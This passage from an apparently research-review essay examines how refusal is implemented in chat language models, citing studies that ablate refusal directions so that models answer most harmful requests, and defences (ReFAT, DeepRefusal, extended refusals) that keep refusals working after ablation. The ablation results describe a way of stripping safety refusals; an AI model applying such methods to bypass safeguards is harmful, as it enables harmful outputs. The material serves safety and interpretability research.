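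Features from a sparse autoencoder help explain this. A small core was active in all the categories, and a longer list was specific to one or a few. The study then removed directions and measured how many harmful prompts were no longer refused.

| Direction removed | Qwen-7B-Chat | Llama-3-8B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| General safety | 12.5% | 14.1% | 1.8% |
| Most effective single category | 73.5% | 39.1% | 14.1% |
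| Mixture of all eleven categories | 87.1% | 69.5% | 81.1% |

The first two rows suggest that models can still refuse through other routes after one direction is removed. The last row suggests otherwise, because removing a single direction built from all the categories stopped most refusals. If the apparent alternatives share that direction, removing it disables them all at once.

The low values for the general safety direction are hard to reconcile with the study's own report that removing it made safety refusals collapse. They also conflict with the large effect of a single direction in Arditi and colleagues' work. Each direction came from only 32 prompts of each kind, so some of the directions may be unreliable.

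With the safety direction removed, the models still refused about 30% to 50% of the requests that were vague, beyond their abilities or addressed to them as if they were human. A refusal circuit can therefore keep working even when removing the safety direction stops safety refusals. For that circuit to explain recovery, fine-tuning would still have to make it respond to harmful requests.

The same study cites Wollschläger and colleagues (2025), who found several independent directions that can control refusal. These directions form refusal cones, which contain every combination of the directions with non-negative weights. Two directions at right angles may still depend on the same earlier computation, so independence is a stronger claim than a difference in angle, and it makes a second route more plausible. However, a direction that can control refusal when researchers manipulate it may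 do little in normal operation.

### Features that appear when others are gone

The closest parallel in refusal to backup heads comes from *Beyond I'm Sorry, I Can't* (Prakash, Yeo and colleagues, 2025), which studied sparse autoencoder features in the chat versions of Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B. Some features that refusal depended on were inactive in the intact models and became active only when others were switched off. If these features were not also blocked, the models still refused many of the prompts.

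The evidence from Llama is weaker than it looks. After the ablation, 74% of the dormant features became active on fixed tokens that surround the user's request, and nearly all of these did so on the marker that opens every text. Llama processes text from left to right, so its activations on that marker can't depend on the request. Features that become active there are responding to the ablation rather than detecting harm. They therefore can't be a second route from harm detection to refusal, although they could still affect refusal because later tokens can attend to the marker.

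In Gemma, the dormant features became active on a wider range of tokens. Amplifying them also made Gemma refuse harmless questions, including one about the benefits of meditation, so they can influence refusal. Amplifying the dormant features in Llama produced garbled text containing the word "no". Prakash and colleagues caution that autoencoders trained from different starting points may share only about 30% of their features, and they haven't repeated the search with other autoencoders.

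### Could the spare route come from pre-training?

Some base models already refuse, so the spare route could exist before post-training. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* cites a further finding by Kissane and colleagues, who wrote the 2024 post on base models, that refusal directions found in chat models also transfer to base models. The paper suggests that post-training amplifies circuits the model already had, though it describes refusal in base models as much weaker.

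This finding is a problem for the idea that pre-training leaves a spare route. If base and chat models refuse through the same direction, removing it disables the old route along with the new one, so the old route could survive only if the directions differ. Reblitz-Richardson found low similarity between the base and chat directions in OLMo-3, which suggests that they can differ, but the surviving route would probably be weak.

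Both findings may be right. Later layers in a base model might respond to the chat direction when researchers add it, even if the base model rarely writes to that direction itself. The base model would then have part of the mechanism for refusal, but not a complete route from a harmful request to a refusal.

### What this implies for an edited model

A model with redundant routes could recover a suppressed behaviour by strengthening a weak parallel route, which could take much smaller weight changes than restoring the deleted direction. *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms* (Chhabra, Zhu and Khalili, 2025) reports a precedent in GPT-2 small, where one backup head took on the name mover role during fine-tuning on the name task.

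However, the name task is a poor analogy for the models that Glass and colleagues edited. GPT-2's backup heads take over at once, with no training, whereas the edited chat models refused only 6% of harmful prompts on average until supervised fine-tuning began. If the edited models had a spare route, it was either too weak to work without training or not connected to harmful requests.

The interventions also differ in what they leave intact. Removing the name movers leaves every other head able to write the correct name. Embedded steering removes the same direction from the output of every layer, so a backup refusal circuit that writes along that direction loses that output too. Components that oppose refusal along the direction lose theirs as well, so after a full edit there is no opposition along it left to weaken. A spare route can survive a full edit only if it can produce refusals through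 other directions.

The edited Llama models may have a weak spare route to refusal. Even with the refusal direction fully removed, they still refused 1% to 8% of the harmful prompts. If the edit covered everything that writes to the residual stream, those refusals didn't need the removed direction. These rates are low enough for labelling errors to matter, and nobody has identified the components behind the refusals or checked whether fine-tuning strengthened them.

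## Does the recovered behaviour run on the original components?

To tell whether the recovered behaviour runs on the original components, researchers need to trace the circuit before the suppression and again after the recovery. Two studies of small models come close to doing this. In one, researchers disrupted a circuit by training and then retrained the model on correct examples, and the original attention heads resumed their original functions. In the other, researchers deleted half of a model's neurons, and performance returned without them. Neither result applies directly to the edited chat models, and each has a simpler explanation than the one it first suggests.

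Fine-tuning also changes circuits when nobody has suppressed anything, so we first need to know how much change is normal.

### Ordinary fine-tuning mostly keeps the heads

Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, studied how Llama-7B keeps track of objects. Each prompt describes objects in seven boxes ("The apple is in Box F") and then asks what one of the boxes contains. Llama-7B gets 66% of these right, while two versions fine-tuned on arithmetic get 82%. Goat-7B was trained with LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains small matrices added to them. Training changed all the weights in FLoat-7B.

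A circuit of 72 attention heads in Llama-7B retrieves the object in a requested box from a list in the prompt. The circuit was traced with path patching, which replaces the signal along a single connection with the signal from another prompt. Some heads find the requested box's position in the list. Others pass that position to the end of the prompt, where a further group uses it to find the object and copy it to the output.

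To check whether the fine-tuned models used the same heads, they measured circuit faithfulness:

faithfulness = F(C) / F(M).

F(M) is the accuracy of the whole model. F(C) is its accuracy when every attention head outside the circuit gives only its average output. All the MLPs keep running, so the measure can't detect changes in them.

| Model | Further training | Whole model | The 72 heads alone | Faithfulness |
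|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B | None | 66% | 66% | 1.00 |
| Vicuna-7B | User conversations | 67% | 65% | 0.97 |
| Goat-7B | Arithmetic, with LoRA | 82% | 73% | 0.89 |
| FLoat-7B | Arithmetic, all weights | 82% | 72% | 0.88 |

Random sets of heads of the same size score 0% or 1%, so the match is not due to chance. But the ratio mostly reflects what Llama-7B could do before arithmetic training, which raised accuracy by 16 percentage points. The original heads alone account for only 6 or 7 of those points. In a recovery experiment, nearly all of the behaviour is a gain over the suppressed model, so a high score is harder to reach and more informative.

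Prakash and colleagues also traced Goat-7B's circuit from scratch and found 175 heads. Of the 72 heads in the original circuit, 54 appear in this one with the same role, whereas choosing the heads for each role at random would give about four matches. They conclude that fine-tuning inserted additional components, but the difference in size is partly due to how many heads they chose to start with. Path patching ranks heads without giving a cut-off, and they began with the top 90 in Llama-7B and the top 200 in Goat-7B.

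Other evidence suggests that the extra heads weren't new. With only the 175 heads in Goat-7B's circuit running, the original Llama-7B scores 77%, up from its normal 66%. Those heads could therefore already perform the task before the arithmetic training, and other heads in Llama-7B were lowering its score. A head that enters the circuit only after fine-tuning may have had the same ability beforehand.

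### Copying activations between two models

Prakash and colleagues introduced cross-model activation patching, which uses two models and one prompt instead of the usual one model and two prompts. They gave Goat-7B a prompt and recorded the outputs of selected heads. They then gave Llama-7B the same prompt and replaced the outputs of the same heads with the recorded ones. The rest of Llama-7B ran as usual. If Llama-7B then answered more accurately, the copied outputs contained something that its own lacked.

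Copying activations from Goat-7B into Llama-7B at the heads that pass on the box's position raised Llama-7B's accuracy substantially. Copying them at the heads that fetch the object raised it to the level of the fine-tuned model. Llama-7B's later layers were therefore able to use Goat-7B's activations directly, although training could have changed how Goat-7B encodes them.

This result shows only that the improvement arises at the fetching heads or before them. The heads themselves may not have improved, because their output depends on everything earlier in the network, and copying it brings any earlier improvements along. Copying the position heads also helps, so at least part of the improvement arises before the fetching heads.

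The method suits recovery experiments because a suppressed model and its recovered version have the same architecture and nearly the same weights.

### When the connections change more than the components

Llama-7B was already fairly good at tracking boxes before fine-tuning. In *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) argue that such cases make fine-tuning appear to change models less than it does. They chose arithmetic tasks that models initially did badly. Fine-tuning raised Pythia-1.4B's accuracy from 18% to 79% on sums with numbers up to 300, and from 19% to 91% on least common multiples. (Neither this Wang nor this Prakash is the lead author of that name cited earlier.)

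They traced circuits at ten checkpoints during training. For each connection between two components, they estimated how much the output would change if the signal along it came from an altered prompt, such as one with a minus sign in place of a plus. The 5% of connections with the highest scores formed the circuit. They then calculated a rate of change,

Δ = average over checkpoints of (items that entered or left the circuit / items in the initial circuit),

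once for connections and once for components. In three tasks, the rate for connections was two to three times the rate for components. Connections also changed more in two larger models and when training adjusted all the weights. New components appeared mainly in the middle and later layers, while the early layers hardly changed. Wang and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning forms new circuits by rewiring existing components.

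Part of this difference follows from the definition of a circuit. A component normally stays in the circuit as long as one of its connections does, so connections would enter and leave the circuit more often than components even if the scores only fluctuated around the cut-off. The rates are also not corrected for how much two traces of an unchanged model would differ.

In the same paper, the circuit for addition and subtraction shared 51 of its 100 most important connections with the circuit for multiplication and division. If a recovered refusal circuit shared half its connections with the original, the two would be no more similar than these arithmetic circuits are.

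The two studies are compatible, since a model can keep the same heads and still change how they connect. It is less clear which pattern to expect in a recovery. A suppressed model starts out performing poorly, like the arithmetic models, but it may already contain most of a working circuit, like Llama-7B.

A more direct test is to stop training from changing particular parts of the model. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Robustness in Finetuned Reasoning Models* applies this test to models that learn to reason from worked examples. The reasoning ability did not develop when training could not change the features that the base and fine-tuned models share, but it did develop when training could not change the features found only in the base model. This shows that training needed the shared features, which overlap between two circuits could not establish.

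### New refusals in old circuits

Refusal training also builds on existing circuits, at least in the toy transformers that Bruijns and colleagues studied. When these models refused one of two copying tasks, they used the components that had mattered most for copying. To trace the refusals, the researchers copied activations from a run on the refused task into a run on the other task and recorded which ones triggered a refusal.

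In models trained equally on both tasks from the start, a single input to the second layer's attention block was enough to trigger refusal, and the MLP contributed nothing. In models trained mostly on copy-last at first, the MLP and two inputs to the attention block all contributed.

The order of pre-training determined whether the two tasks shared the old components, but not whether refusal reused them. When the tasks shared components, the models also began to refuse the task they were supposed to keep, especially early in training.

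Two models that behave alike can therefore acquire different refusal circuits from the same training, because they started with different circuits. The same might be true of recovery, so a result from one edited chat model might not apply to another. But these toy models had never refused before, so the experiment concerns how refusal first arises.

### Breaking and restoring the name circuit

Chhabra and colleagues came closest to a full before-and-after comparison, in a study of GPT-2 small. They used a task in which the right answer is the name that occurs only once. Wang, Variengien and colleagues had already traced the model's circuit for this task.

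Fine-tuning the model on 6,360 sentences with wrong names suppressed the behaviour. One version of the data ended each sentence with a name that hadn't appeared in it, such as "Stephanie". Another ended each sentence with the repeated name, so that Mark gave flowers to Mark. A third version, which changed the second mention of the giver, had no noticeable effect on the circuit.

The unfamiliar names suppressed the behaviour only partly. In an example with John and Mary, the model still ranked "Mary" first after three epochs, with a logit of 21.70 against 21.40 for "Elizabeth", which makes "Mary" about 1.35 times as likely. The repeated names had a much greater effect. After five epochs, the average logit difference between the right name and the repeated one fell from 3.55 to −11.06.

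Most of the damage was in the heads of the original circuit. With repeated names, the name movers promoted the repeated name, and the heads that normally suppress the right name suppressed the repeated one instead.

Chhabra and colleagues confirmed this with cross-model patching from the corrupted model into the original. The result of such a test can depend heavily on what is copied. Copying only the attention pattern of L8H11 (head 11 in layer 8) made the original model worse at the task, while copying the head's whole output made it better.

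Retraining the corrupted models on correct sentences, for as many epochs as they had spent on the wrong ones, restored the behaviour and made them better at it than the original model. The name mover head L9H9 again attended to the right name and copied it. The circuits traced in the two recovered models had a faithfulness of 95% and 96%, compared with 87% for the original circuit in GPT-2 small.

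Prakash and colleagues ran the old circuit inside the new model, whereas Chhabra and colleagues traced a new circuit in each recovered model. The 95% in Chhabra and colleagues' results therefore means that the new circuit, not the old one, explains nearly everything the recovered model does on the task. They argue that the original mechanism returned based on the resemblance between the circuits and the behaviour of individual heads. The recovered circuits also contain some heads that the original circuit lacked.

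They ran the original circuit in a model that they had never corrupted but had fine-tuned on correct sentences. After three epochs, the logit difference had risen to 11.56, and the original heads alone produced about 9.3 of it, or 80%. After 100 epochs, the heads' share was about 98%. They don't report this share for the recovered models, although it would have been the best measure of reuse.

The backup head L10H10 became a name mover in the uncorrupted model, where its direct contribution to the logit difference rose from 0.4 to 1.8. That model had nothing to recover from, so the head was not compensating for damage. Training on the name task turns backup heads into name movers even without corruption, so new name movers in a recovered model may have nothing to do with the corruption.

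### The same pattern with dates

Chhabra and colleagues repeated the experiment on a second task in GPT-2 small. Given "The war lasted from the year 1717 to the year 17", the model should continue with a number above 17. Their score was the total probability of later years minus that of earlier years.

Three epochs of training on sentences in which wars ended before they began brought this score to −97%. Most of the attention heads dropped out of the circuit, and the MLPs switched from favouring later years to favouring earlier ones. After three epochs on correct sentences, the score was 94%, and the newly traced circuit alone achieved 88% of the total probability difference. Head L9H1, which was missing from the corrupted circuit, was back and again attended to the starting year. The layer 9 MLP also favoured later years again.

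The return of L9H1 is good evidence that the recovered behaviour runs on the original components, but weaker evidence that anything specific to the task survived in them. GPT-2 small may have only one easy way to learn this task, in which case retraining would give the same head the same role even if its earlier weights for the task were gone. Ruling that out would require resetting the head before retraining.

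It is also unclear whether this is reuse or reversal. Heads and MLPs took on the wrong behaviour during suppression and returned to the right one during retraining, so retraining undid the suppression, at least in function. Chhabra and colleagues didn't compare the weights, so we can't tell whether these also moved back towards their original values. In the edited chat models of Glass and colleagues, refusals returned while the edit stayed in place, and the GPT-2 experiments contain nothing equivalent.

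### Recovery after losing half the neurons

Lo, Cohen and Barez (2024), in *Large Language Models Relearn Removed Concepts*, fine-tuned several small models to recognise the names of people, places and organisations in news text. They ranked all the neurons by saliency, meaning how differently they responded to place names and to other words. They then deleted the most salient half by setting their weights to zero, and trained the models again on the same news text.

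The performance measure is F1, which combines the share of marked names that are correct with the share of actual names that the model finds. A perfect score is 1. The figures are averages over three runs.

| Model | Neurons removed | Before | After pruning | After 2 epochs | After 8 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT | Most salient half | 0.937 | 0.034 | 0.915 | 0.928 |
| DistilGPT2 | Most salient half | 0.434 | 0.385 | 0.454 | 0.507 |
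| DistilGPT2 | Random half | 0.443 | 0.219 | 0.330 | 0.453 |

The diagrams of the retrained DistilBERT show the pruned neurons as inactive, so the recovery seems to come from the surviving half. Unlike Chhabra and colleagues' models, which could reuse their old components, this model had lost many of its own.

In DistilGPT2, removing a random half of the neurons as a control did far more harm than removing the half that responded most to place names. The most salient neurons were therefore not the ones the model depended on most. This is evidence against Lo and colleagues' view that DistilBERT's collapse proves they had removed the neurons that mattered for place names. They didn't run the control on DistilBERT, where losing any half of the neurons might have been just as destructive.

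The damage to DistilBERT wasn't specific to places either. The score of 0.034 covers all kinds of names, and removing the half that responded most to people's names instead reduced the overall score to almost the same level, 0.037.

The speed of the recovery is also weak evidence that the original components were reused. The original DistilBERT learned the whole task in three epochs on the same text, starting from a general language model, so recovering most of it in two is hardly faster. DistilGPT2 ended up better than before pruning, which suggests that its first three epochs were too few. A model that had never learned the task, with half its neurons removed, might have done equally well.

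### Where the place names went

Lo and colleagues report that the concept moved to earlier layers. In DistilBERT, the last layer's share of the salient neurons fell from 22% to 9%, while layer 4's share (of 6 layers) rose from 14% to 20%. The larger GPT-2 doesn't fit this description well. Its salient neurons spread more evenly, but the last layer had the largest share after retraining, up from 0.8% to 11.2%.

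The figures for DistilGPT2 are difficult to use. The last layer has 26% of the salient neurons in the pruning experiment but 7% in the random control, though both figures describe the same kind of model before any pruning. This gap is as large as the shift that retraining supposedly caused, so either the runs vary widely or one set of figures contains an error.

Their other main finding is that the retrained model represented the concept in neurons that had already represented something similar. To measure this, they compared the average meaning of the five words that activated a neuron most before pruning with that of the top five after retraining. One DistilBERT neuron had responded to words including "Bronze" and "Egyptian". After two epochs of retraining, it still responded to "Egyptian", but also to "Palestinian", "Maltese" and "Damascus".

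A weakness of this comparison is that a neuron that hasn't changed at all gets the highest possible similarity score. Saliency is also only a rank among the neurons in the model, so when the top half is removed, neurons from the middle of the old ranking move to the top without learning anything. A neuron with high saliency and high similarity may just be an unchanged neuron that used to rank just below the removed ones.

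The experiment with people's names fits the explanation even less. After retraining, those names were most salient in layers 5 and 6, where the average similarity between old and new words was only 0.11 and 0.04, so most neurons there must have changed what they responded to. Lo and colleagues warn against drawing a definite link between similarity and relearning.

Lo and colleagues' evidence is also only correlational, by the distinction between correlational and causal evidence in *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (2025). They didn't remove the neurons that seemed to have taken over and check whether performance fell again. Chhabra and colleagues did test causes, using patching.

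### Does the damage decide which parts take over?

The two studies suggest that retraining reactivates the old components where they survive and recruits related ones where they are gone. This is plausible because in both cases training would make the smallest change to the starting weights that restores the behaviour. But the studies differ in model, task, type of suppression and method of analysis, so the type of damage is only one possible reason for their different results. Nobody has applied both kinds of damage to the same circuit and traced which components the recovered behaviour uses.

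The part of the rule about surviving components has better support than the part about recruitment, because Chhabra and colleagues found the pattern in two tasks using causal methods. The part about recruitment is partly true by necessity, because a model without its old neurons has to use others, but whether it prefers related ones is uncertain.

Model size may also matter. All these recoveries took place in models with at most 12 layers. Among the three models that Wang and colleagues fine-tuned on arithmetic, the largest, with 6.7 billion parameters, had the highest rates of change in both components and connections. An 8-billion-parameter chat model may therefore be less likely to recover its original heads as cleanly as GPT-2 small did. However, Prakash and colleagues found a stable circuit in a 7-billion-parameter model, though nobody had suppressed that circuit.

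Chhabra and colleagues retrained their models only on sentences that demonstrated the missing behaviour, and Lo and colleagues reused the text from which their models had first learned the task. Such data are unusually favourable to recovery and can teach the behaviour from scratch, so it is hard to tell what the surviving parts contributed. By contrast, only about one in a thousand examples in the supervised fine-tuning of the edited chat models was a refusal.

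Broader training data don't necessarily disturb a circuit. Chhabra and colleagues examined GPT-2 after general instruction training and found a logit difference of 5.39 on the name task, compared with 3.55 for the original model. The circuit they traced in the instruction-trained model had a faithfulness of 98%. But they didn't corrupt a model and then retrain it on general data, which would have been closer to the refusal experiment.

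Both tasks are also narrow. The name task has one right answer, and the date task requires only a larger number. Refusal requires the model to recognise many kinds of harm and can be worded in many ways, so different components could more easily produce what looks like the same behaviour.

The edited chat models fall between the two kinds of damage. A full edit leaves every attention head and MLP in place but stops them from writing along the refusal direction. If the rule holds, the heads and MLPs that took part in refusal before the edit should take part again, but write partly in other directions. Some of the connections would then be new, and counting the returning heads would not show this.

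## When does training build a new mechanism instead?

The best evidence that training builds a new mechanism comes from safety training in which researchers switch off the refusal direction and still require the model to refuse. Some chat models then refuse nearly every harmful request with the direction off, so the refusals must come from a mechanism that was missing or too weak before. The researchers tested behaviour and didn't trace circuits, so their results don't show whether training built this mechanism or strengthened it.

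### Training refusals with the direction switched off

Yu, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2024), in *Robust LLM safeguarding via refusal feature adversarial training*, fine-tuned three chat models on 5,000 harmful requests with refusals and 5,000 harmless ones with helpful answers. Their method, ReFAT, removes the refusal direction from the activations with probability p while the model processes a harmful request. Averaged over the training examples, the loss is

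The training loss is L = −p log P(refusal | harmful request, direction removed) − (1 − p) log P(refusal | harmful request) − log P(answer | harmless request). For p between 0 and 1, minimising it trains the model to refuse harmful requests both with and without the direction, while still answering harmless ones. A higher p puts more weight on refusing without the direction.

The first term rewards refusals that don't need the direction. Training changes the activations, so Yu and colleagues recalculated the direction every four steps.

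DeepRefusal, the method of Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Surface Alignment*, calculates the direction d once, before training, and keeps it fixed. Random draws then decide where to remove it:

h′ = h − q m d(dᵀh).

Here q is drawn for each layer and m for each token position, and each is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise. At the preferred setting of p = 0.5, a given layer therefore loses the direction at a given position 25% of the time. Training uses the usual supervised fine-tuning loss, computed while the direction is being removed in this way. Some training examples also start with 20 to 25 tokens of a harmful answer, so that the model learns to refuse even after it has begun to comply.

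The table shows how many harmful requests each model answered after its refusal direction was removed. The two studies used different tests, so only figures within a row are comparable.

| Method | Model | Original model | Same training with the direction left in place | Direction removed during training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReFAT | Llama-3-8B | 53.3% | 50.8% | 10.4% |
| ReFAT | Mistral-7B | 85.6% | 70.0% | 21.1% |
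| ReFAT | Gemma-7B | 92.8% | 44.2% | 18.8% |
| DeepRefusal | Llama-3-8B | 92.5% | 77.7% | 0.2% |
| DeepRefusal | Llama-2-7B | 90.4% | 80.6% | 36.9% |
| DeepRefusal | Gemma-7B | 78.9% | 77.4% | 0.0% |

Training on refusals with the refusal direction in place usually gave little protection, so most of the protection came from removing the direction during training. Xie and colleagues also calculated the refusal direction for Llama-3-8B in three other ways. With any of these directions removed, the trained model answered at most 1.3% of the requests.

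The ReFAT results have held up less well. Brugere, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *INSEP*, applied ReFAT to eight models and recalculated the direction for each trained model. After ablation, the average harm score was 0.643 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.455 for models with no defence. They were presenting a competing defence and used ReFAT's default settings, which may not suit every model. But Xie and colleagues also recalculated the direction during training, as ReFAT does, and their Llama-3-8B still answered 75.8% of harmful requests after ablation. They found that the recalculated direction was unstable and often no longer controlled refusal. When it doesn't control refusal, removing it would put little pressure on the model to learn another way to refuse.

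Neither ReFAT nor DeepRefusal includes a circuit analysis of the trained models. Yu and colleagues showed that, before this training, several jailbreaks worked by weakening the refusal signal, and that restoring the signal blocked them. After training, they examined only behaviour, though two of their sample replies offer some evidence about the mechanism. Llama-3-8B usually refuses with "I cannot provide". With the refusal direction removed, the ReFAT version began one reply with "The old 'don't do this' alert!" before declining. Removing the direction still changed the opening, so something else probably produced the refusal that followed.

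### How much pressure it takes

Xie and colleagues varied p in Llama-3-8B and tested each trained model twice, once with the direction they had found in the original model removed and once with a direction recalculated for the trained model removed. They also measured how often each model refused harmless requests that sound risky.

| p | Chance of removal at a given layer and position | Harmful requests answered without the original direction | Harmful requests answered without the recalculated direction | Harmless requests refused |
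|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 76.6% | 77.7% | 20.0% |
| 0.1 | 1% | 56.6% | 79.7% | 22.0% |
| 0.3 | 9% | 11.1% | 73.5% | 23.5% |
| 0.5 | 25% | 0.4% | 3.3% | 28.5% |
| 0.7 | 49% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 40.5% |
| 1 | 100% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 49.5% |

At p = 0.3, most refusals no longer needed the original direction but still depended on a single new one. At p = 0.5, removing either direction had almost no effect. So moderate pressure seems to have moved refusal to another direction, and stronger pressure seems to have made it independent of any single direction that Xie and colleagues tried.

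The refusal direction can also change when nothing is ablated during training. After ordinary refusal training, Llama-2-7B answered 20.7% of harmful requests with its original refusal direction ablated and 73.3% with the recalculated direction ablated. A new refusal direction therefore doesn't show that training worked around an ablation.

At p = 1, the model refused about half of the harmless requests (last column), so it may simply have learned to refuse more of everything. That can't explain the result at p = 0.5, because Llama-3-8B refused more harmless requests after ordinary refusal training (39.5%) than it did at p = 0.5, yet still answered 83.5% of the harmful ones once the direction was removed. The sweep covers one model and seems to include a single run per setting. Elsewhere in the paper the figure for p = 0.5 is 0.2% instead of 3.3%, so differences of a few points mean little.

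### Longer refusals without any ablation

Training can make refusal resistant to ablation without ever removing the direction. In *An Embarrassingly Simple Defense Against LLM Abliteration Attacks*, Abu Shairah, Hammoud and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned three chat models on 4,289 harmful prompts with extended refusals and 5,711 ordinary requests with helpful answers. Each extended refusal describes the topic neutrally, then refuses and gives an ethical reason. The models were trained only to imitate these replies.

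They then chose the direction whose removal reduced refusals most while leaving at least 70% of the replies coherent, and removed it. They also measured the distance between the models' average final hidden states for harmful and harmless prompts.

| Model | Refusals after ablation, original | Refusals after ablation, extended | Distance after ablation, original | Distance after ablation, extended |
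|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 20.7% | 92.7% | 83.3 | 61.0 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 15.1% | 90.9% | 67.0 | 71.9 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 13.6% | 96.7% | 47.5 | 65.0 |

Abu Shairah and colleagues argue that the extended models keep refusing because ablation shrinks this distance less than it does in the original models. The Llama-2 figures don't fit that explanation well, because after ablation the original model had a larger distance than the extended one but refused far less often.

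Brugere and colleagues provide a clearer counterexample. Their method, INSEP, trains a model to keep refusing while making harmful and harmless prompts hard to tell apart along the refusal direction. In Llama-3.2-1B, the squared distance between the averages for the two kinds of prompt fell from 5.06 to 0.05 at the layer they examined. The trained model still refused, and its harm score after the refusal direction was ablated was only 0.032, compared with 0.540 for the original model. A classifier could still separate the prompts almost perfectly along another direction, but removing that direction didn't stop the refusals either. The refusals depended on something that neither direction captured and that Brugere and colleagues didn't identify.

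The refusal rates for the extended models may be somewhat too high. The judge classified replies as safe or unsafe, so a neutral description of the topic could count as a refusal even if the model never declined. About 11% of the ablated Llama-2 model's replies were incoherent. If the judge counted all of these as refusals, the true rate would be about 82%, still four times the original model's.

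Abu Shairah and colleagues didn't train a comparison model on short refusals of the same prompts, so the length of the replies might matter less than the extra refusal training. However, ordinary refusal training did little in the studies of ReFAT and DeepRefusal. The opening words may matter too. Labunets found in OLMo-2 1B that repetitive openings concentrate the training signal in a few directions. Varied openings can spread the signal and the resulting changes in activations over more directions, which makes refusals harder to remove. Extended refusals start with a description of the topic instead of a stock phrase, so they might work the same way.

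### New circuits or wider use of old ones?

Abu Shairah and colleagues describe their training as dispersing the refusal signal, while Xie and colleagues describe theirs as rebuilding the refusal mechanism. *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* goes further and concludes that each round of its training must yield a new mechanism. Switching off the known directions doesn't establish this, because the circuit behind the new refusals could have existed before training but been too weak to matter.

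The original models didn't start from nothing either. With the refusal direction removed, the original Gemma-7B in the DeepRefusal study still gave no harmful answer to 21.1% of the requests, and the original Llama-3-8B to 7.5%. Some of these replies may have been useless rather than refusals, but training could strengthen whatever produced any real refusals among them. Chat models also have refusal components outside the main safety direction, including some for declining vague requests.

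A model can already resist ablation when it is released. Reblitz-Richardson tested OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS-20B on requests that hadn't been used to find its refusal directions. Removing the direction measured at the end of the prompt stopped only 4% of the refusals. Removing another direction, averaged over the model's reasoning, stopped 88%, but only by making the replies incoherent. Refusal can therefore be spread over many directions even when researchers haven't applied one of these defences, so finding it spread out doesn't show that training built a new circuit in response to ablation.

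To distinguish construction from spreading, researchers would need to identify the components and connections that produce the refusals that survive ablation, then examine the same parts in the original model with the same direction removed. If those parts already responded to harmful requests and made refusal slightly more likely, training strengthened an old route. If they did neither, training built at least part of a new one. Another test is to repeat the training while preventing changes to the suspected old route. The studies of ReFAT, DeepRefusal and extended refusals include none of these measurements.

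The amount of training suggests that the rebuilding was modest. DeepRefusal trained for one pass over about 6,500 examples in batches of 16, or roughly 400 updates. It also used LoRA with rank 16, so the change to each matrix could depend on at most 16 independent patterns in its input. This is probably enough to connect existing harm detection to refusal in a new way. It seems too little to teach a model from scratch to recognise many kinds of harm, although small changes in many layers could add up.

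### When training does not find a way round

Removing a direction during training doesn't always make a model learn the same behaviour in another way. Concept ablation fine-tuning (Casademunt et al., 2025) relies on this. It removes directions for unwanted concepts throughout training so that the model learns the task without using them.

*Learning from Negative Examples* (Enkhbayar, 2025) reports a small test of a similar method. Fine-tuning on insecure code labelled "DO NOT USE" raised the rate at which a model produced insecure code from 16.7% to 76.7%. Enkhbayar then identified four sparse autoencoder features that were unusually active when a model produced such code. Setting them to zero while the model wrote its answers left the rate at 88%, but keeping them at zero during fine-tuning reduced it to 0%.

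Enkhbayar concludes that redundant circuits compensated for the missing features in the first case, and that training with the features disabled removed the learned association. But the four features may never have caused the behaviour, since amplifying them had no significant effect either. In that case, the fine-tuning itself might have removed the behaviour. Enkhbayar doesn't say which examples this training used and doesn't report the same training with the features left on, so the test can't distinguish these explanations.

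The results from concept ablation fine-tuning and DeepRefusal needn't conflict, because the two methods' losses reward different things. DeepRefusal removes a direction that refusals depend on and penalises the model for not refusing, so the loss rewards any other way of producing refusals. In concept ablation fine-tuning, if the model can learn its task without the removed concept, the loss doesn't reward reproducing that concept elsewhere.

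Timing matters as well. Suppose a layer writes h = Wz, and an ablation throughout training changes this to h′ = h − d dᵀh. If g is the gradient of the loss with respect to h′, the gradient for W is

(I − d dᵀ) g zᵀ,

where I is the identity matrix. Its component along d is (dᵀ − dᵀ) g zᵀ = 0. In plain gradient descent, training therefore never changes what the layer writes along d. Later layers receive nothing along d, so they don't learn to respond to it differently either.

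Unlike ablation throughout training, a weight edit made before training changes only the starting value of W. The gradient is then g zᵀ, which can have a component along d. The chat models with embedded steering could therefore have recovered through the original direction, which ablation would have blocked. DeepRefusal's success doesn't show that these models built a separate route.

ReFAT and DeepRefusal ablate the original refusal direction only during training. The trained models can still use that direction, so any new route to refusal may work alongside the old one instead of replacing it.

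### Which conditions favour rebuilding?

Strong, direct pressure against relying on the existing mechanism is the best-supported condition for building a new one. In the DeepRefusal experiments, refusal became independent of any single direction only when the refusal direction was removed often enough during training. Training on refusal examples alone rarely achieved this. But this evidence is about directions rather than circuits, so it is still a conjecture that the same pressure makes new circuits more likely.

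None of these studies varied the learning rate to test whether a model would reuse its old circuit or build a new one. In Jain and colleagues' letter-counting models, a higher rate damaged the old circuit. That would leave less to reuse, but it doesn't show that recovery at a high rate creates a new mechanism.

Long training could favour building a new mechanism by wearing down old representations and giving new ones time to form. The evidence is indirect and partly against this. DeepRefusal worked within a single epoch. When Brugere and colleagues extended INSEP training from 150 to 900 steps, the separation along the refusal direction, which was already close to its minimum, changed little. Neither result shows how long a new circuit takes to form.

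If a model has no usable circuit for a behaviour, training has no complete circuit to reuse. The new circuit may still consist largely of old parts, as it did when the toy transformers of Bruijns and colleagues first learned to refuse. Training may be more likely to build a new circuit when the surviving one is weaker, but this is still a conjecture.

The edited chat models met few of these conditions, because their fine-tuning data contained few refusals and their ability to recognise harm was probably intact. Fine-tuning therefore seems unlikely to have built an entirely new refusal circuit, but a new connection from harm detection to refusal would have required much less training.

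## Does deeper removal slow the return?

If fine-tuning restores a behaviour by reusing circuits that survived the suppression, destroying more of those circuits should slow its return. Most test results fit this prediction, but many also fit other explanations. The best evidence comes from small models that behave alike but started from different weights. The ones that kept the old weights relearned the behaviour much faster.

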